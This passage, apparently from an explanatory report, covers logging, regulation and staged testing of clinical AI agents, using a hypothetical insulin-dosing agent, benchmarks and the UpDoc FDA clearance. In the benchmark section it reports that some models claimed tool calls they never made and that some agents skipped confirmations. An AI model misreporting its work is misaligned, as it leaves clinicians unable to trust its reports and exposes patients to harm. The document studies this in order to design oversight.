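- Article 26 sets the same minimum for the deployer, here the clinic, for the logs it controls. The deployer must also assign oversight to competent people and ensure that any input data it controls is relevant to the system's purpose.

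None of these duties applied in October 2026. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, amended the Act that July, partly because technical standards and national arrangements for assessing products were late. According to Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published*, high-risk systems in fields such as employment and education now have until 2 December 2027 to comply, and those in products under EU product-safety law have until 2 August 2028.

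White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act* states that the August 2028 date applies to AI in medical devices. An agent that sets insulin doses would almost certainly be a medical device that an outside body must assess, which would make it high-risk under the Act. An agent that only books appointments might not be high-risk. Software for triaging emergency patients is on the Act's separate list of high-risk uses, so it could fall under the December 2027 date instead.

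Developers may be able to comply later than the official dates. According to the law firm COBALT, a high-risk system already on the market when the rules start to apply has to meet the new requirements only after substantial changes to its design, and the Regulation doesn't clarify what counts as substantial. A clinic could buy an insulin agent in July 2028 and run it for years outside these logging duties. If the developer then replaced the language model inside it, whether the exemption had ended could be disputed. The Omnibus also lets the European Commission limit duties under the AI Act where medical-device law already gives equivalent protection, so the logging duties for devices could still change.

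Even after August 2028, the Act won't specifically require a log to include the date of a laboratory result. Article 12 lists what the log must contain for systems that identify people remotely by face or other biometric features, including the input data that led to a match, but it has no such list for medical systems. If the developer's risk assessment had identified outdated laboratory results as a hazard, the age of the kidney result would be relevant to a known risk, and Article 12 would probably require the system to be able to record it. If the assessment had missed that hazard, the developer could argue that "checked kidney function" was a sufficient entry.

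Articles 14 and 26 might help the patient more than Article 12. An overseer who can't see the date of a result can hardly judge the dose, so a screen that omits the date might breach Article 14. The clinic chose which laboratories the agent would search, so it might also be responsible under Article 26 for giving the agent a nine-month-old result. Neither article would guarantee that an investigator could still find the date.

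### Standards for AI logs

Developers will look to technical standards to decide what such a log should contain. The main international project is ISO/IEC 24970. In June 2026, *Two standards, one architecture* (Smith, 2026) reported that it had reached the final-draft stage. A European standard on the same subject, prEN 18229-1, had gone out for comment. Neither was finished then, and catalogue entries list publication dates of 30 May 2027 for CEN-CENELEC's *prEN 18229-1* (2026) and 14 June 2027 for CEN-CENELEC's *prEN ISO/IEC 24970* (2025), the European edition of the international standard.

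The abstract of ISO/IEC's *Artificial intelligence — AI system logging* describes common capabilities and an information model for logging events, for use with a risk management system. Like that standard, the European draft isn't specific to any sector. A developer can use a general standard to decide how to structure and protect a log entry. The standard is unlikely to mention kidney results, though, so the developer would still need to use their own risk assessment to decide whether to log the date.

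### The cost of keeping everything

If the law leaves so much open, a clinic could keep all the text. Suppose each run produces about 200 kB, including every prompt, response and tool result. A thousand runs a day would produce 200 MB, or about 73 GB a year. Ten years of logs would fit on one ordinary hard drive. At an assumed price of two US cents per gigabyte per month, storing a year's text would cost about $1.50 a month. Backups and a searchable index would cost several times as much, but far less than an hour of a physician's time.

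Reading the logs costs much more than storing them. At six characters a word, 200 kB is about 33,000 words, or more than two hours of reading at 240 words a minute. Reading a full day's logs would take about 2,300 hours, which is a full working day for nearly 290 people. Much of the text is repetition, because the software usually resends the earlier steps to the model with each new request, but someone still has to find the one line with the January date.

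Audio and images change the arithmetic. The sizes below are assumptions based on common formats.

| Material kept for each run | Size per run | 1,000 runs a day for a year |
|---|---|---|
| Text | 0.2 MB | 73 GB |
| A 15-minute conversation, compressed | 3.6 MB | 1.3 TB |
| The same conversation, uncompressed | 29 MB | 10.5 TB |
| One photograph | 3 MB | 1.1 TB |
| A CT scan with 500 images | 262 MB | 96 TB |

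The log doesn't need its own copy of a CT scan, because the hospital's image archive already keeps one. For audio, the log often has the only copy, so deleting it removes the only evidence of what people said. If a transcript attributes a father's illness to his son, the recording may be the only way to tell whether the speech-to-text software made the mistake. But a recording also contains the voices of relatives who aren't patients, and speech is harder to de-identify than text.

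These costs are estimates. The legal texts and agent-log proposals discussed here give no measured figures for storage costs or for the share of log entries that anyone reads. Petronella, which sells a managed service, claims that clinics without one rarely review their logs, but it offers no figures to support this.

Prakash and colleagues' figures for their own governance scheme come only from a simulation of three invented healthcare organisations. Compared with a lighter scheme, theirs increased tool-call logging by 57% and improved the minimisation of patient data by 77%. They assumed the event probabilities, detection rates and adoption curves behind these numbers. In their model, more logging is compatible with less copying of patient data, but no hospital has yet confirmed this.

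### The case for recording everything

Supporters of full recording argue that nobody can tell beforehand which details will matter. Before the injury, the date of a routine kidney test would have seemed irrelevant. The original text may also be the only evidence of what the model received and produced, since rerunning the model can give a different answer and the vendor may have retired it. And if the developer chooses what to log, a party that may be at fault decides what an investigator can see.

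Tallam cites an older computer security principle, from Saltzer and Schroeder, that a system which can't prevent a compromise should at least record it reliably. Likewise, a clinic that can't stop every wrong dose can at least keep the records it needs to learn from each one, and text records take up very little storage.

A full log would have contained the January date but not the newer result from the outside laboratory. Even a full log records only what passed through the agent's software, which may not include the most important fact.

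### The case for recording by risk

Under this approach, the clinic records the most detail about the actions that could do the most harm. An appointment reminder gets one line, while an insulin change gets a full decision record with its sources and dates. Investigators can read such records in minutes, and the clinic keeps less private information about patients who were never at risk. The approach also suits a standard like ISO/IEC 24970, which developers will use with a risk management system. It also fits European data protection law, which requires organisations to limit personal data to what they need for their purpose and to keep it no longer than necessary.

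Logging riskier steps in more detail requires someone to foresee the risk. Looking up a kidney result changes nothing in the chart, so a crude scheme would classify it as low-risk and log one line. The clinic can avoid this by logging every step that contributed to the most dangerous action in a run in as much detail as the action itself. Because the agent might not reach that action until the end, the software has to keep the full detail of each step until the run finishes, then discard what the clinic doesn't need.

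A clinic that decides how much to log based on an action's risk can still misjudge that risk. If the agent books a cancer patient's scan for the wrong month, the log entry may say only "appointment booked", although the mistake could be fatal. The clinic needs to revise its logging rules regularly as it learns which supposedly minor actions cause harm.

### The case for recording little beyond the note

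Some clinicians and hospital lawyers would keep little beyond the clinical note, the orders and the EHR's ordinary access log. Patients tell clinicians about abortions, addictions, violent partners and thoughts of suicide, and a full log copies these disclosures into a system that engineers and vendors may be able to open. HIPAA's Security Rule covers that copy as fully as the original, so the clinic has to protect each additional log too. A thief who gets into the log gets years of conversations at once. If the vendor or a company that hosts its model also stores the text, the clinic needs contracts that require them to give it the same protection.

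Logs also create legal exposure. After an injury, a lawyer may find that the software recorded 30 warnings about old kidney results in the preceding months and that nobody acted on them. The hospital would have been easier to defend if the warnings had never been stored. US law protects some internal safety reviews from use in lawsuits, but usually not routine operational logs. Clinicians also have reason for concern, because a log that times every approval to the second can be used to monitor staff.

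A log that nobody reads doesn't protect anyone. It may do harm if managers accept its existence as proof of oversight and stop looking for better safeguards. Medicine has long relied on notes and conversations, and nobody asks physicians to record every thought before changing a dose.

This argument is weakest in its comparison with a physician. An investigator can ask a physician why she raised a dose, and she can remember that she never saw a date. An agent has no such memory, and in the insulin run it wrote the note that hid the problem. The argument from legal exposure is also weaker than it seems, because the same log might show that the clinic acted properly and that the developer's software was at fault. A hospital without a log may be unable to prove either. The log that exposes a hospital to liability also gives the injured patient a chance to find out what happened.

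The concerns about privacy and unread logs are much stronger. They are reasons to limit copies, access and retention, but they don't justify leaving out the few facts that explain a dose. A line with the kidney value, its source and its date adds about 100 bytes to the log, and a thief would learn little from it that isn't already in the chart. Software can also search every entry for a few chosen patterns. A nightly search for dose increases based on kidney results more than six months old would have found this patient the same evening, even if nobody opened the log.

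### References instead of copies

Storing a reference to the patient's data can limit copying. The log entry for the kidney result would then contain the result's identifier in the EHR instead of its value. The data stays in the EHR under its access controls, and an investigator with permission can follow the reference.

This works until the source changes. Suppose the laboratory finds that it mixed up two samples and corrects the January eGFR from 71 to 34. An investigator who follows the reference may find 34 and conclude that the agent ignored a low result, when the agent actually saw 71. References can also fail when the clinic moves to a new EHR, merges duplicate charts or loses access to the patient's glucose app.

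References to a fixed version of the record solve part of the problem, as long as the EHR keeps old versions and a replacement EHR can still retrieve them. It is safer to copy the few values that determined the dose, with their units, dates and sources, and to use references for everything else. For the insulin run, the log would copy three glucose readings, one kidney result and the dosing limits, and use references for the medicine list and the patient's earlier messages.

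### Deleting in stages

A clinic can also keep full detail for a limited time and a shorter decision record for much longer. The limit should depend on how long an injury takes to be discovered. The insulin patient's severe low blood sugar came after six days, so keeping full detail for 30 days would have been enough. A cancer scan booked for the wrong month might go unnoticed for a year.

The AI Act's six-month minimum is another reason to avoid a very short retention period, at least for products sold in Europe. If the full text is an automatically generated log under Article 19, deleting it after 30 days would break the rule, even if the developer keeps the decision records and considers those the required logs. Six months may also be too short, because patients often bring legal claims a year or more after an injury.

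Full records are worth keeping longer for runs that escalated, runs in which a tool failed or a clinician overrode the agent, and any run that led to a complaint or an injury. On its own, this rule would have failed in the insulin case. Nothing in the run looked unusual, so the clinic would have deleted the details that evening and needed them six days later. The rule therefore works only if the clinic first keeps every run in full long enough for hidden errors to surface.

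The clinic should also keep a random sample of ordinary runs. If it saves only the failures, it can't tell whether old kidney results are more common in runs that end badly or just as common in the others.

The table shows what such a plan might require at 1,000 runs a day. It assumes that 20% of runs escalate or fail, that a decision record takes 5 kB, and that the clinic keeps long-term records for ten years.

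| What the clinic keeps | For how long | Storage after ten years |
|---|---|---|
| Full text of every run | Six months | 37 GB |
| Decision record for every run, with the deciding values and dates | Ten years | 18 GB |
| Full text of runs that escalated or failed | Ten years | 146 GB |
| Full text of a random 1% of runs | Ten years | 7 GB |

The total is about 208 GB, compared with 730 GB for keeping all the text. The saving in storage costs is negligible, and the clinic would no longer hold the full text of about four fifths of runs after six months. Reading also becomes manageable, since a 5 kB record takes about three and a half minutes and one person could check 20 a day in a little over an hour.

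This combination seems better than any of the three positions alone, although nobody has compared them in a working clinic. It would have kept the January date for ten years and the full text long enough to investigate the patient's low. The sizes and retention periods would need adjusting for state medical-records law, for agents that record audio, and for children, whose right to sue often lasts longer.

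The clinic also needs to be able to suspend scheduled deletion for a single patient within hours, in its own systems and in those of the vendor and the company that hosts the model. Once the clinic has reason to expect a claim, a court can penalise it for destroying relevant records or let a jury infer that the records were unfavourable to it.

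## How much testing should come before and during autonomy

The records used to explain an injury can also help a clinic decide, before any patient is at risk, whether an agent is ready to act without approval. Suppose a developer gives the insulin agent's model 1,000 written questions such as "Three fasting readings average 144 mg/dL and none is below 70. What does the rule prescribe?", and the model answers them all correctly. These questions supply the facts, but the agent had to find them itself, so the same model would still have raised this patient's dose based on a nine-month-old kidney result.

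### Testing the whole run

*Toward Workflow-Aware Benchmarking for Healthcare NLP Agents* (2026) separates tests of what a model knows, how an agent uses tools and memory over several steps, and how it performs in a simulated workflow with interruptions and handovers. An agent can do well on the first two and still hand a nurse an incomplete case. Success in a simulated workflow supports claims only about the episodes tested, so it doesn't establish that the agent saves time or keeps patients safe.

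For the insulin agent, a whole-run test needs a copy of the EHR with invented patients. The tester plants a fault, lets the agent run and then inspects the EHR and the message queue. The table gives some examples.

| Planted fault | Correct result | Where the tester looks |
|---|---|---|
| The kidney result is nine months old | The dose stays at 20 units and a nurse receives the case | Insulin order, escalation record |
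| A reading of 62 arrives after approval but before release | The approval lapses and the dose stays at 20 units | Order history |
| The EHR accepts the order but its confirmation never arrives | The dose rises once, to 22 units | Order versions in the EHR |
| The nurse does not respond within two hours | The supervising physician receives the case and the dose stays at 20 units | Times of sending and acceptance |
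| The messaging system is down | The new order does not take effect without its message | Insulin order, message queue |

Testers can't rely on an agent's own report, because some agents report work they haven't done. In *PatientAgentBench*, two of the Qwen models sometimes reported completing tool calls they had never made, and the researchers could detect this only by checking the record of tool calls. Stronger agents more often skipped a confirmation or passed on a tool's output without checking it against the patient's request. Pass rates for carrying out the workflow correctly ranged from 58% to 98%.

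### Benchmarks in simulated health records

Some benchmarks test agents in a simulated EHR, but they differ in how much of a run they check. MedAgentBench has 300 tasks written by physicians. *Can LLM Judges Catch Unsafe Clinical Actions?* (2026) explains that the benchmark's server acknowledges an order without saving it, so a score reflects the order an agent proposed, not its effect on the record. A high score on the original set is also very little evidence of how well an agent prescribes, because only three of the tasks require a medication order. The researchers had to write 15 more to study medication errors.

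*PhysicianBench* (Liu, Mohiuddin and colleagues, 2026) also checks the effects of an agent's actions. Its 100 tasks come from real electronic consultations, in which a primary care physician asks a specialist for written advice. A panel of 11 physicians reviewed the tasks. The agent works on a de-identified patient record in a fresh EHR server and makes 27 tool calls on average. Scripts then search the EHR for the order that should exist, with the right drug, dose and frequency. A language model grades the reasoning and the notes against written criteria.

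GPT-5.5, the best of 12 models, completed 46% of the tasks on a single attempt. Claude Opus 4.6 completed 32%, and the best open model completed 19%. These results date from May 2026, and newer models may do better. The tasks have 6.7 checkpoints on average, so an agent with an independent 89% chance of passing each checkpoint would pass all of them in about 46% of tasks.

GPT-5.5 succeeded in all three attempts on only 28% of tasks. If every task had the same 46% chance of success, it would have succeeded three times in a row on about 10% of them, so the model seems to handle some tasks reliably and others only some of the time. A clinic should therefore run each test case several times, since one success may not repeat.

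The software around the model also affects performance. In *MedHarnessBench*, Tang and Wang (2026) ran eight agents on 342 tasks, including the 100 from PhysicianBench, with and without a software layer they had developed for healthcare. The layer helps the agent gather evidence, keep track of the workflow and verify its actions. The model, prompt and tools stayed the same. With the layer, task success rose in 19 of 24 combinations of agent and setting, and partial completion rose in 22. A vendor's score for the model alone therefore doesn't measure how well the product a clinic installs performs.

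Tang and Wang measured success as Pass@3, which normally counts a task as solved if any of three attempts succeeds, although a patient gets only the first attempt. They also scored whether someone could reconstruct the run and whether the agent had verified its consequential actions. Merely calling a checking tool didn't count as verification. An agent can reach the right result from stale evidence, and a score based only on the final result would count that as a success.

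None of these benchmarks sets a pass mark for clinical use, so a clinic has to choose its own. *Reinforcement Learning for Tool-Calling Agents in Fast Healthcare Interoperability Resources (FHIR)* (2026) describes its best system's score of 77% correct as "well below the bar" for autonomy, and few clinicians would disagree.

### Hyperscribe's scoring lists

Hyperscribe, the Canvas Medical agent that turns audio of a visit into chart updates, has one of the most detailed published evaluations of a clinical agent in use. Shah and colleagues assembled 823 cases, 736 from real visits and 87 invented. For each case, two clinicians independently compared several of the agent's notes, chose the best and the worst, and wrote a rubric that listed and weighted what a good note should contain. A language model then scored the notes using the rubric. The researchers accepted a rubric only if the best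 note's lowest score in three rounds was higher than the worst note's highest.

The team tested seven versions of Hyperscribe this way, generating ten notes per case for each version, about 57,000 in all. The median score was 84.0% at baseline and stayed near that level through three rounds of changes to prompts and formats. It rose to 94.7% when the team moved to newer underlying models and stayed there in two later versions that cut costs.

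The lower scores matter more for safety. The lower quartile, the score that a quarter of notes fall below, rose from 54% to 81%, but a quarter of the notes in the better version still missed about a fifth or more of the weighted criteria. The scores don't show how many of those omissions could have harmed a patient.

The clinicians also found it especially hard to write rubrics for treatment plans, including medication changes, follow-up visits and imaging orders, which are the parts of a note closest to an agent's actions. Only 4.4% of the cases were high acuity. The team used the same cases to compare successive versions, so the final scores may be somewhat too high. Testing on new cases would show whether the improvement holds.

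Still, the evaluation let the team block a bad release, because each new version had to go through the full set before clinicians received it. A similar set for the insulin agent would have to score the EHR order and the escalation as well as the note.

### What FDA reviewed for UpDoc

UpDoc's product resembles the hypothetical insulin agent more closely. FDA cleared it on 23 December 2025, and UpDoc (2026) announced the clearance on 25 June 2026, calling it the first medical software to use patient-facing large language models. Clearance means FDA considered the product substantially equivalent to one already on the market, in this case d-Nav, another insulin-dose calculator.

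FDA did not require a clinical trial. FDA's *510(k) Substantial Equivalence Determination Decision Summary* lists clinical studies as "Not applicable", and the company's own summary in the clearance documents from FDA (2025) states that "No clinical testing was performed." The evidence consisted of software tests, cybersecurity tests and studies of whether patients and clinicians could use the product safely.

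The system's design makes this less surprising. According to Steptoe's *The Weekly Inference*, the language model conducts the conversation, while a fixed algorithm calculates the dose. A clinician sets the starting dose, the target and the adjustment rule for each patient. By default, one adjustment can't exceed 20%. If a patient reports a symptom that the plan doesn't cover, the system locks and tells the patient to seek medical attention. Repeated dose decreases trigger a clinician's review.

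A fixed formula can give a wrong dose if the conversation supplies a wrong number, for example if the software records a spoken "one fourteen" as 140. Testing the formula alone would miss this error, so a test has to start with the patient's voice and end with the instruction the patient receives. FDA's documents don't list kidney function among the patient data used to calculate the dose. If a patient's kidneys fail, safety depends on low readings lowering the dose, the patient reporting symptoms, or a clinician changing the plan.

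In its release, the company describes a broader product, claiming that the platform also facilitates laboratory orders, documents its work in the EHR and is in initial deployment at four health systems, of which it names Cleveland Clinic, Allegheny Health Network and UCSF Health. The use FDA cleared covers insulin instructions, with no mention of laboratory orders. An Allegheny physician quoted in the release refers to the "future integration" of UpDoc with Allegheny's EHR, so the two were apparently not yet connected.

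The release also cites a Stanford trial led by the company's founders. *Use of Voice-Based Conversational Artificial Intelligence for Basal Insulin Prescription Management* (Nayak, Vakili and colleagues, 2023) compared usual care with a smart speaker that asked patients for their readings each day and adjusted their long-acting insulin. The trial randomised 39 adults with type 2 diabetes, of whom 32 completed enrolment and were analysed. After eight weeks, 13 of the 16 patients with the speaker had reached their glucose target, compared with 4 of 16 in usual care. The speaker group had 11 mild episodes of low blood sugar and the usual-care group had 10, with no severe episodes in either group.

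These results are encouraging for automatic dose adjustment. But the trial ran in 2021 and 2022 with a rule-based program on Amazon's Alexa, before UpDoc added a large language model. It covered only once-daily insulin, while the cleared product also supports mealtime insulins. Most of the data were self-reported. Average glucose rose in the usual-care group, and Nayak and colleagues acknowledge that this may have exaggerated the benefit. The trial was also much too small to show that severe low blood sugar is rare.

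### What a clean record can prove

Suppose an agent completes n cases and reviewers find no serious error. If the true error rate is p, the chance of such a clean record is (1 − p)ⁿ. The usual 95% upper bound is the rate at which that chance falls to 5%:

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, which gives p ≈ 3/n when n is large.

The 3 comes from the natural logarithm of 0.05, which is about −3. The true error rate could be higher than the bound, but the agent would then have had less than a 5% chance of producing no errors.

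| Cases without a serious error | 95% upper bound | Serious errors still possible in 10,000 runs |
|---|---|---|
| 250 | 1.2% | 120 |
| 1,250 | 0.24% | 24 |
| 30,000 | 0.01% | 1 |

Utah's plan reduces physician review after 250 and then 1,250 patients. Even if all those renewals were free of serious error, they would be far from enough to rule out harm to one patient in 1,000. None of the 16 patients who used the Stanford speaker had a severe low, but the exact upper bound on the rate is still about 17%. One serious error in n cases raises the upper bound to about 4.7/n, or 1.9% for 250 cases.

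The formula assumes that cases are independent and resemble those the agent will handle later. Hyperscribe's 736 real cases came from only 168 patients, so they provide less information than cases from 736 separate patients would. Even when the overall error rate is low, a small group may have too few cases to rule out a high rate within it. If only 10 of 250 insulin patients have failing kidneys, finding no errors in those 10 is compatible with an error rate of up to 26% among such patients.

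The formula also assumes that reviewers notice every serious error. If they catch only 30%, as in some of the studies of automation bias, the bound after 250 cases with no serious errors found rises from 1.2% to 4%. The clinic could estimate its own reviewers' detection rate by planting known errors among the cases, and adjust the bound accordingly.

A clinic that runs the agent weekly for 200 patients would need almost three years to reach 30,000 cases, and reviewing them at five minutes each would take 2,500 hours of clinicians' time. Simulated cases can reduce the testing needed for known dangers. Suppose a tester runs 300 varied cases in which a glucose reading below 70 arrives after approval, and the software stops every one. The failure rate in that situation is then probably below 1%. If such late readings occur in one run in 100, they should lead to a wrong dose in fewer than one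 run in 10,000.

This works only for dangers that someone has thought of, and only if the estimate of how often they occur is right. Nobody at the clinic had thought of the outside laboratory. Testing on real cases under review is slower and more expensive, but it can reveal dangers nobody anticipated.

### Agreement and escalated cases

Two agents can have the same rate of agreement with physicians but differ greatly in risk. In 1,000 cases, one might have 30 disagreements about whether to recheck a patient in two weeks or three, while the other has 30 about doses that could cause severely low blood sugar. Agreement is often used to measure safety because it is easy to count, but the clinic should grade each disagreement by the harm it could do.

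Agreement between the physician and the agent also can't reveal a mistake they share, such as basing an insulin dose or a metformin renewal on an incomplete record. The reviewer therefore needs the patient's full record, including outside results, and should choose a dose before seeing the agent's. The clinic also has to track what happens to patients. For example, counting episodes of severe low blood sugar in the month after each dose change would include harm that neither the agent nor the reviewer foresaw.

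Escalated cases also distort the figures. Suppose the agent handles 800 of 1,000 cases without a serious error and escalates the other 200. The upper bound on its serious error rate is about 0.38%, but this applies only to the 800 cases it handled, which were probably easier. If the clinic later loosens the escalation triggers to save time, the agent will start to act on cases for which it has no track record.

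Before loosening an escalation trigger, the clinic can have the agent record what it would have done in each escalated case. The clinician decides without seeing that proposal, and a reviewer compares the two afterwards. The comparison shows how risky loosening the trigger would be and how many escalations were unnecessary.

### Reviewing runs after release

Once an agent acts without prior approval, clinicians can still review a sample of its runs. If they review a random 5% and 1% of runs contain an error, the sample will include one error per 2,000 runs on average:

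2,000 × 0.05 × 0.01 = 1

In the clinic with 200 weekly runs, those 2,000 runs take ten weeks, during which the agent makes 20 errors and the reviewers have a chance to see one. If they catch 30% of the errors they look at, they will find one about every 33 weeks. For a serious error that occurs once in 10,000 runs, even reviewers who catch every error they look at would wait about 19 years on average to see one.

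Reviewers who check a 5% sample will also be slow to detect that an agent has become worse. If an update doubled the error rate to 2%, they would expect to find two errors in ten weeks instead of one, a difference that chance could easily produce. Over several months, this kind of later review gives a rough estimate of how often a common error occurs.

Reviewers can find more errors by choosing which runs to read. Suppose 100 of the 2,000 runs have a warning sign, such as a recent fall in the patient's kidney function, and these contain ten of the 20 errors. A clinician who reads those 100 will see ten errors, compared with about one in 100 runs chosen at random. But if the clinic reviews only runs with known warning signs, it will miss the faults that nobody expected. It could instead read 80 of the marked runs and 20 random others, which would find about eight errors. It would then need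 to calculate the error rate separately for each group, because combining them would give a rate of 8% when the true rate is 1%.

Clinicians' complaints are another source of evidence. Shah and colleagues report that error reports fell from 79% of the comments on Hyperscribe in September 2025 to 30% in December, which they attribute to repairs. These percentages are shares of 107 voluntary comments, not error rates, and Shah and colleagues note that a lack of feedback can mean users have stopped engaging. Complaints still have an advantage over sampling, because a clinician who notices something odd can report it the same day.

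### Changes that restart testing

A clean record applies only to the version of the system that produced it. New underlying models improved Hyperscribe's scores, but they could equally have been worse at something the old models did safely. The table shows which changes to the insulin agent should restart testing and how much testing to repeat after each.

| Change | What could go wrong | What the clinic repeats |
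|---|---|---|
| New model or model version | Any step may behave differently | All whole-run tests, then a period of prior review |
| New prompt | The agent may read data or escalate differently | All whole-run tests, with extra review of the step that changed |
| New data source | Units, dates or duplicate results may mislead the agent | Tests with faulty data, then a check of real retrieved values |
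| New dosing rule | Doses may be wrong near a limit | Calculations at every limit, then prior review |
| EHR update | Orders may fail or take effect twice | Tests of every action in a copy of the EHR |
| New clinic or patient group | Earlier evidence may not apply | A trial run without the power to act, then prior review |

Connecting the outside laboratory would be an improvement, but it also belongs in this table. If that laboratory reports a different kidney measure under a similar name, the agent could read a dangerous result as normal. Running a small set of fixed cases every night would help the clinic detect an unannounced model update from the vendor.

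Strictly, the case count n in the 3/n rule restarts at zero with each new model. No clinic could collect 30,000 clean cases after every update, so clinics have to rely more on simulated runs and a temporary return to prior review. The most labor-intensive part of the simulation can be reused. Hyperscribe's clinicians spent 919 hours on the evaluation, mostly writing and checking rubrics, but testing each further version cost only about $3,600 in computing.

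UpDoc and FDA agreed on a plan for changes that don't need a new submission. It covers default settings, new insulin products, dosing options, screens and new ways of entering data. After each change, the software must pass all regression tests, which check that existing functions still work. Data from a new source must exactly match manually entered values, according to FDA's decision summary.

None of the categories explicitly includes replacing the language model. For changes outside the plan, the company assesses whether it needs a new submission, which FDA requires if the change could significantly affect safety or effectiveness. Patients report their readings and symptoms through the language model, so the clinic should at least repeat the tests that begin with speech after a replacement, even if the company argues that the dosing formula is unchanged.

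### Granting and withdrawing authority

Test results matter only if the agent's authority depends on them. This is the central principle of the American Medical Association's framework of 13 October 2026, which Kallur quotes as saying that authority should be "earned through evidence and maintained through demonstrated performance". Under the framework, clinicians ask what function the AI performs, what evidence supports it, what happens if it fails, what it may do and under which oversight, and who is accountable. They should revisit the evidence and the permissions regularly. The review should be more rigorous when the possible harm is greater, but Kallur's summary gives no error rate or number of cases.

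Liu and Liu propose two documents that could make the principle concrete. One, an automation scope of practice, records what the agent may do and under what conditions, much as a nurse's scope of practice does for a nurse. For the insulin agent, it might permit increases of 2 units, at most once a week, up to a total of 40 units, for adults with type 2 diabetes and a recent kidney result above a set level. Anything else would need a clinician.

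An autonomy safety case then links each permission to evidence from the site where the agent works, and lists the remaining risks. Engineers have long written safety cases for railways and nuclear plants. For the insulin agent, the claim might be that fewer than one dose increase in 1,000 exceeds what a physician with the full record would accept. The evidence would include the whole-run tests, the reviewed cases and the reviewers' measured catch rate. The remaining risks should include the missing connection to outside laboratories, which someone might then have questioned before the injury.

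Liu and Liu also propose that the system withhold, downgrade or suspend an action if the conditions for it are not met. The thresholds below are illustrative.

| Response | What it affects | Condition | How authority returns |
|---|---|---|---|
| Withhold | One dose change | The kidney result is too old | A clinician decides the case |
| Downgrade from A3 to A2 | Dose increases for all patients | The model has changed, or reviewers find three flawed doses in 100 runs | The whole-run tests pass, and 250 reviewed cases show no serious error |
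| Suspend | All of the agent's dose changes | A patient suffers a severe low that the dose may have caused, or log entries are missing | Staff find the cause, test the repair and renew the approval |

Software should apply these conditions automatically, because a committee that meets monthly could leave a faulty agent running for weeks. The clinic should agree on them before the agent starts work, because after a year without obvious trouble, staff will have arranged their days around the agent and may find reasons to wait for more evidence.

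A suspension can be temporary. Even an agent that makes a serious error in one run in 10,000 has about a 65% chance of making at least one in a year at this clinic. One injury is therefore not enough to conclude that the error rate is unacceptable, but the clinic should still stop the action until it knows whether other patients face the same danger.

Withdrawing authority also creates work. If the insulin agent drops to A2, a physician has to review up to 200 proposed doses a week, which takes nearly 17 hours at five minutes each. A clinic that has no one to do this will hesitate to downgrade the agent when it should. The safety case ought to name the people who would take over and include at least one test of the handover.

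These proposals are still mostly untested. Liu and Liu call for independent evaluation of the proposals' feasibility, burden and effects on care. *Trustworthy Agentic AI* (Syed, Ahmed and colleagues, 2026) proposes a similar series of decision gates, from an agent's specification to its monitoring, and states that nobody has yet validated the series empirically.

### Human care as the comparison

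Critics object that physicians don't have to make 30,000 clean dose changes before they are allowed to prescribe. Usual care also harms patients, often through delay. Nayak and colleagues report that nearly a quarter of the 33 million US adults with type 2 diabetes have poorly controlled glucose, and that clinicians typically adjust insulin only at visits three to six months apart. In their trial, patients receiving usual care had an average of 1.6 dose adjustments in eight weeks, compared with 7.3 for those using the speaker. If a clinic takes three years to prove that an agent is almost perfect, its patients live with high glucose in the meantime, which damages eyes, nerves and kidneys.

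This is a strong argument against demanding near-perfection from every agent. A fairer standard would be the care that patients now receive. If physicians made a serious error in one dose change in 500, then 1,500 clean cases would be enough to suggest the agent was no worse. But hospitals rarely know their physicians' error rate. To measure it, they would have to review a sample of physicians' dose changes the same way they review the agent's, which many physicians might not welcome. The comparison should also count patients whose dose nobody adjusted in time.

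There are still reasons to require more of software than of physicians. A physician has years of supervised training, and her mistakes mostly affect her own patients, whereas a faulty update can reach every clinic that uses the product on the same day. She may also notice that a patient looks unwell, or remember that the patient mentioned a hospital stay, even when no rule requires her to check. The Stanford trial supports using a fixed rule that a clinician approved for each patient, but it offers little support for releasing a less predictable agent early.

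The objection that testing would burden small hospitals is harder to answer. Hyperscribe's 919 clinician hours equal 23 weeks of full-time work for one person. A rural hospital with 50 insulin runs a week would need more than 11 years to reach 30,000 cases. Such hospitals also have the fewest specialists, so their patients may gain the most from an agent that adjusts doses between visits. If only large hospitals can do the testing, patients who already have better access to care will benefit first.

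Sharing the work would remove much of this burden. Several hospitals could pool their reviewed cases, and an independent group could maintain one set of simulated runs and repeat it after each update. The vendor could pay for the tests without choosing the cases or withholding the results. Both the AMA's framework and Liu and Liu's call for proportionate governance would allow lighter testing for an agent that only books appointments.

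Pooled evidence can't show whether an agent's connections work at a particular hospital, though. The insulin agent might have worked safely at 50 other clinics whose EHRs received outside laboratory results and still have failed at this one. Each hospital therefore needs a short local test of its data sources, orders and escalation chain, perhaps with 30 planted cases over a few days. A hospital that can't run this test can't know whether the pooled results apply to its patients, and should continue to have a clinician approve each dose change.
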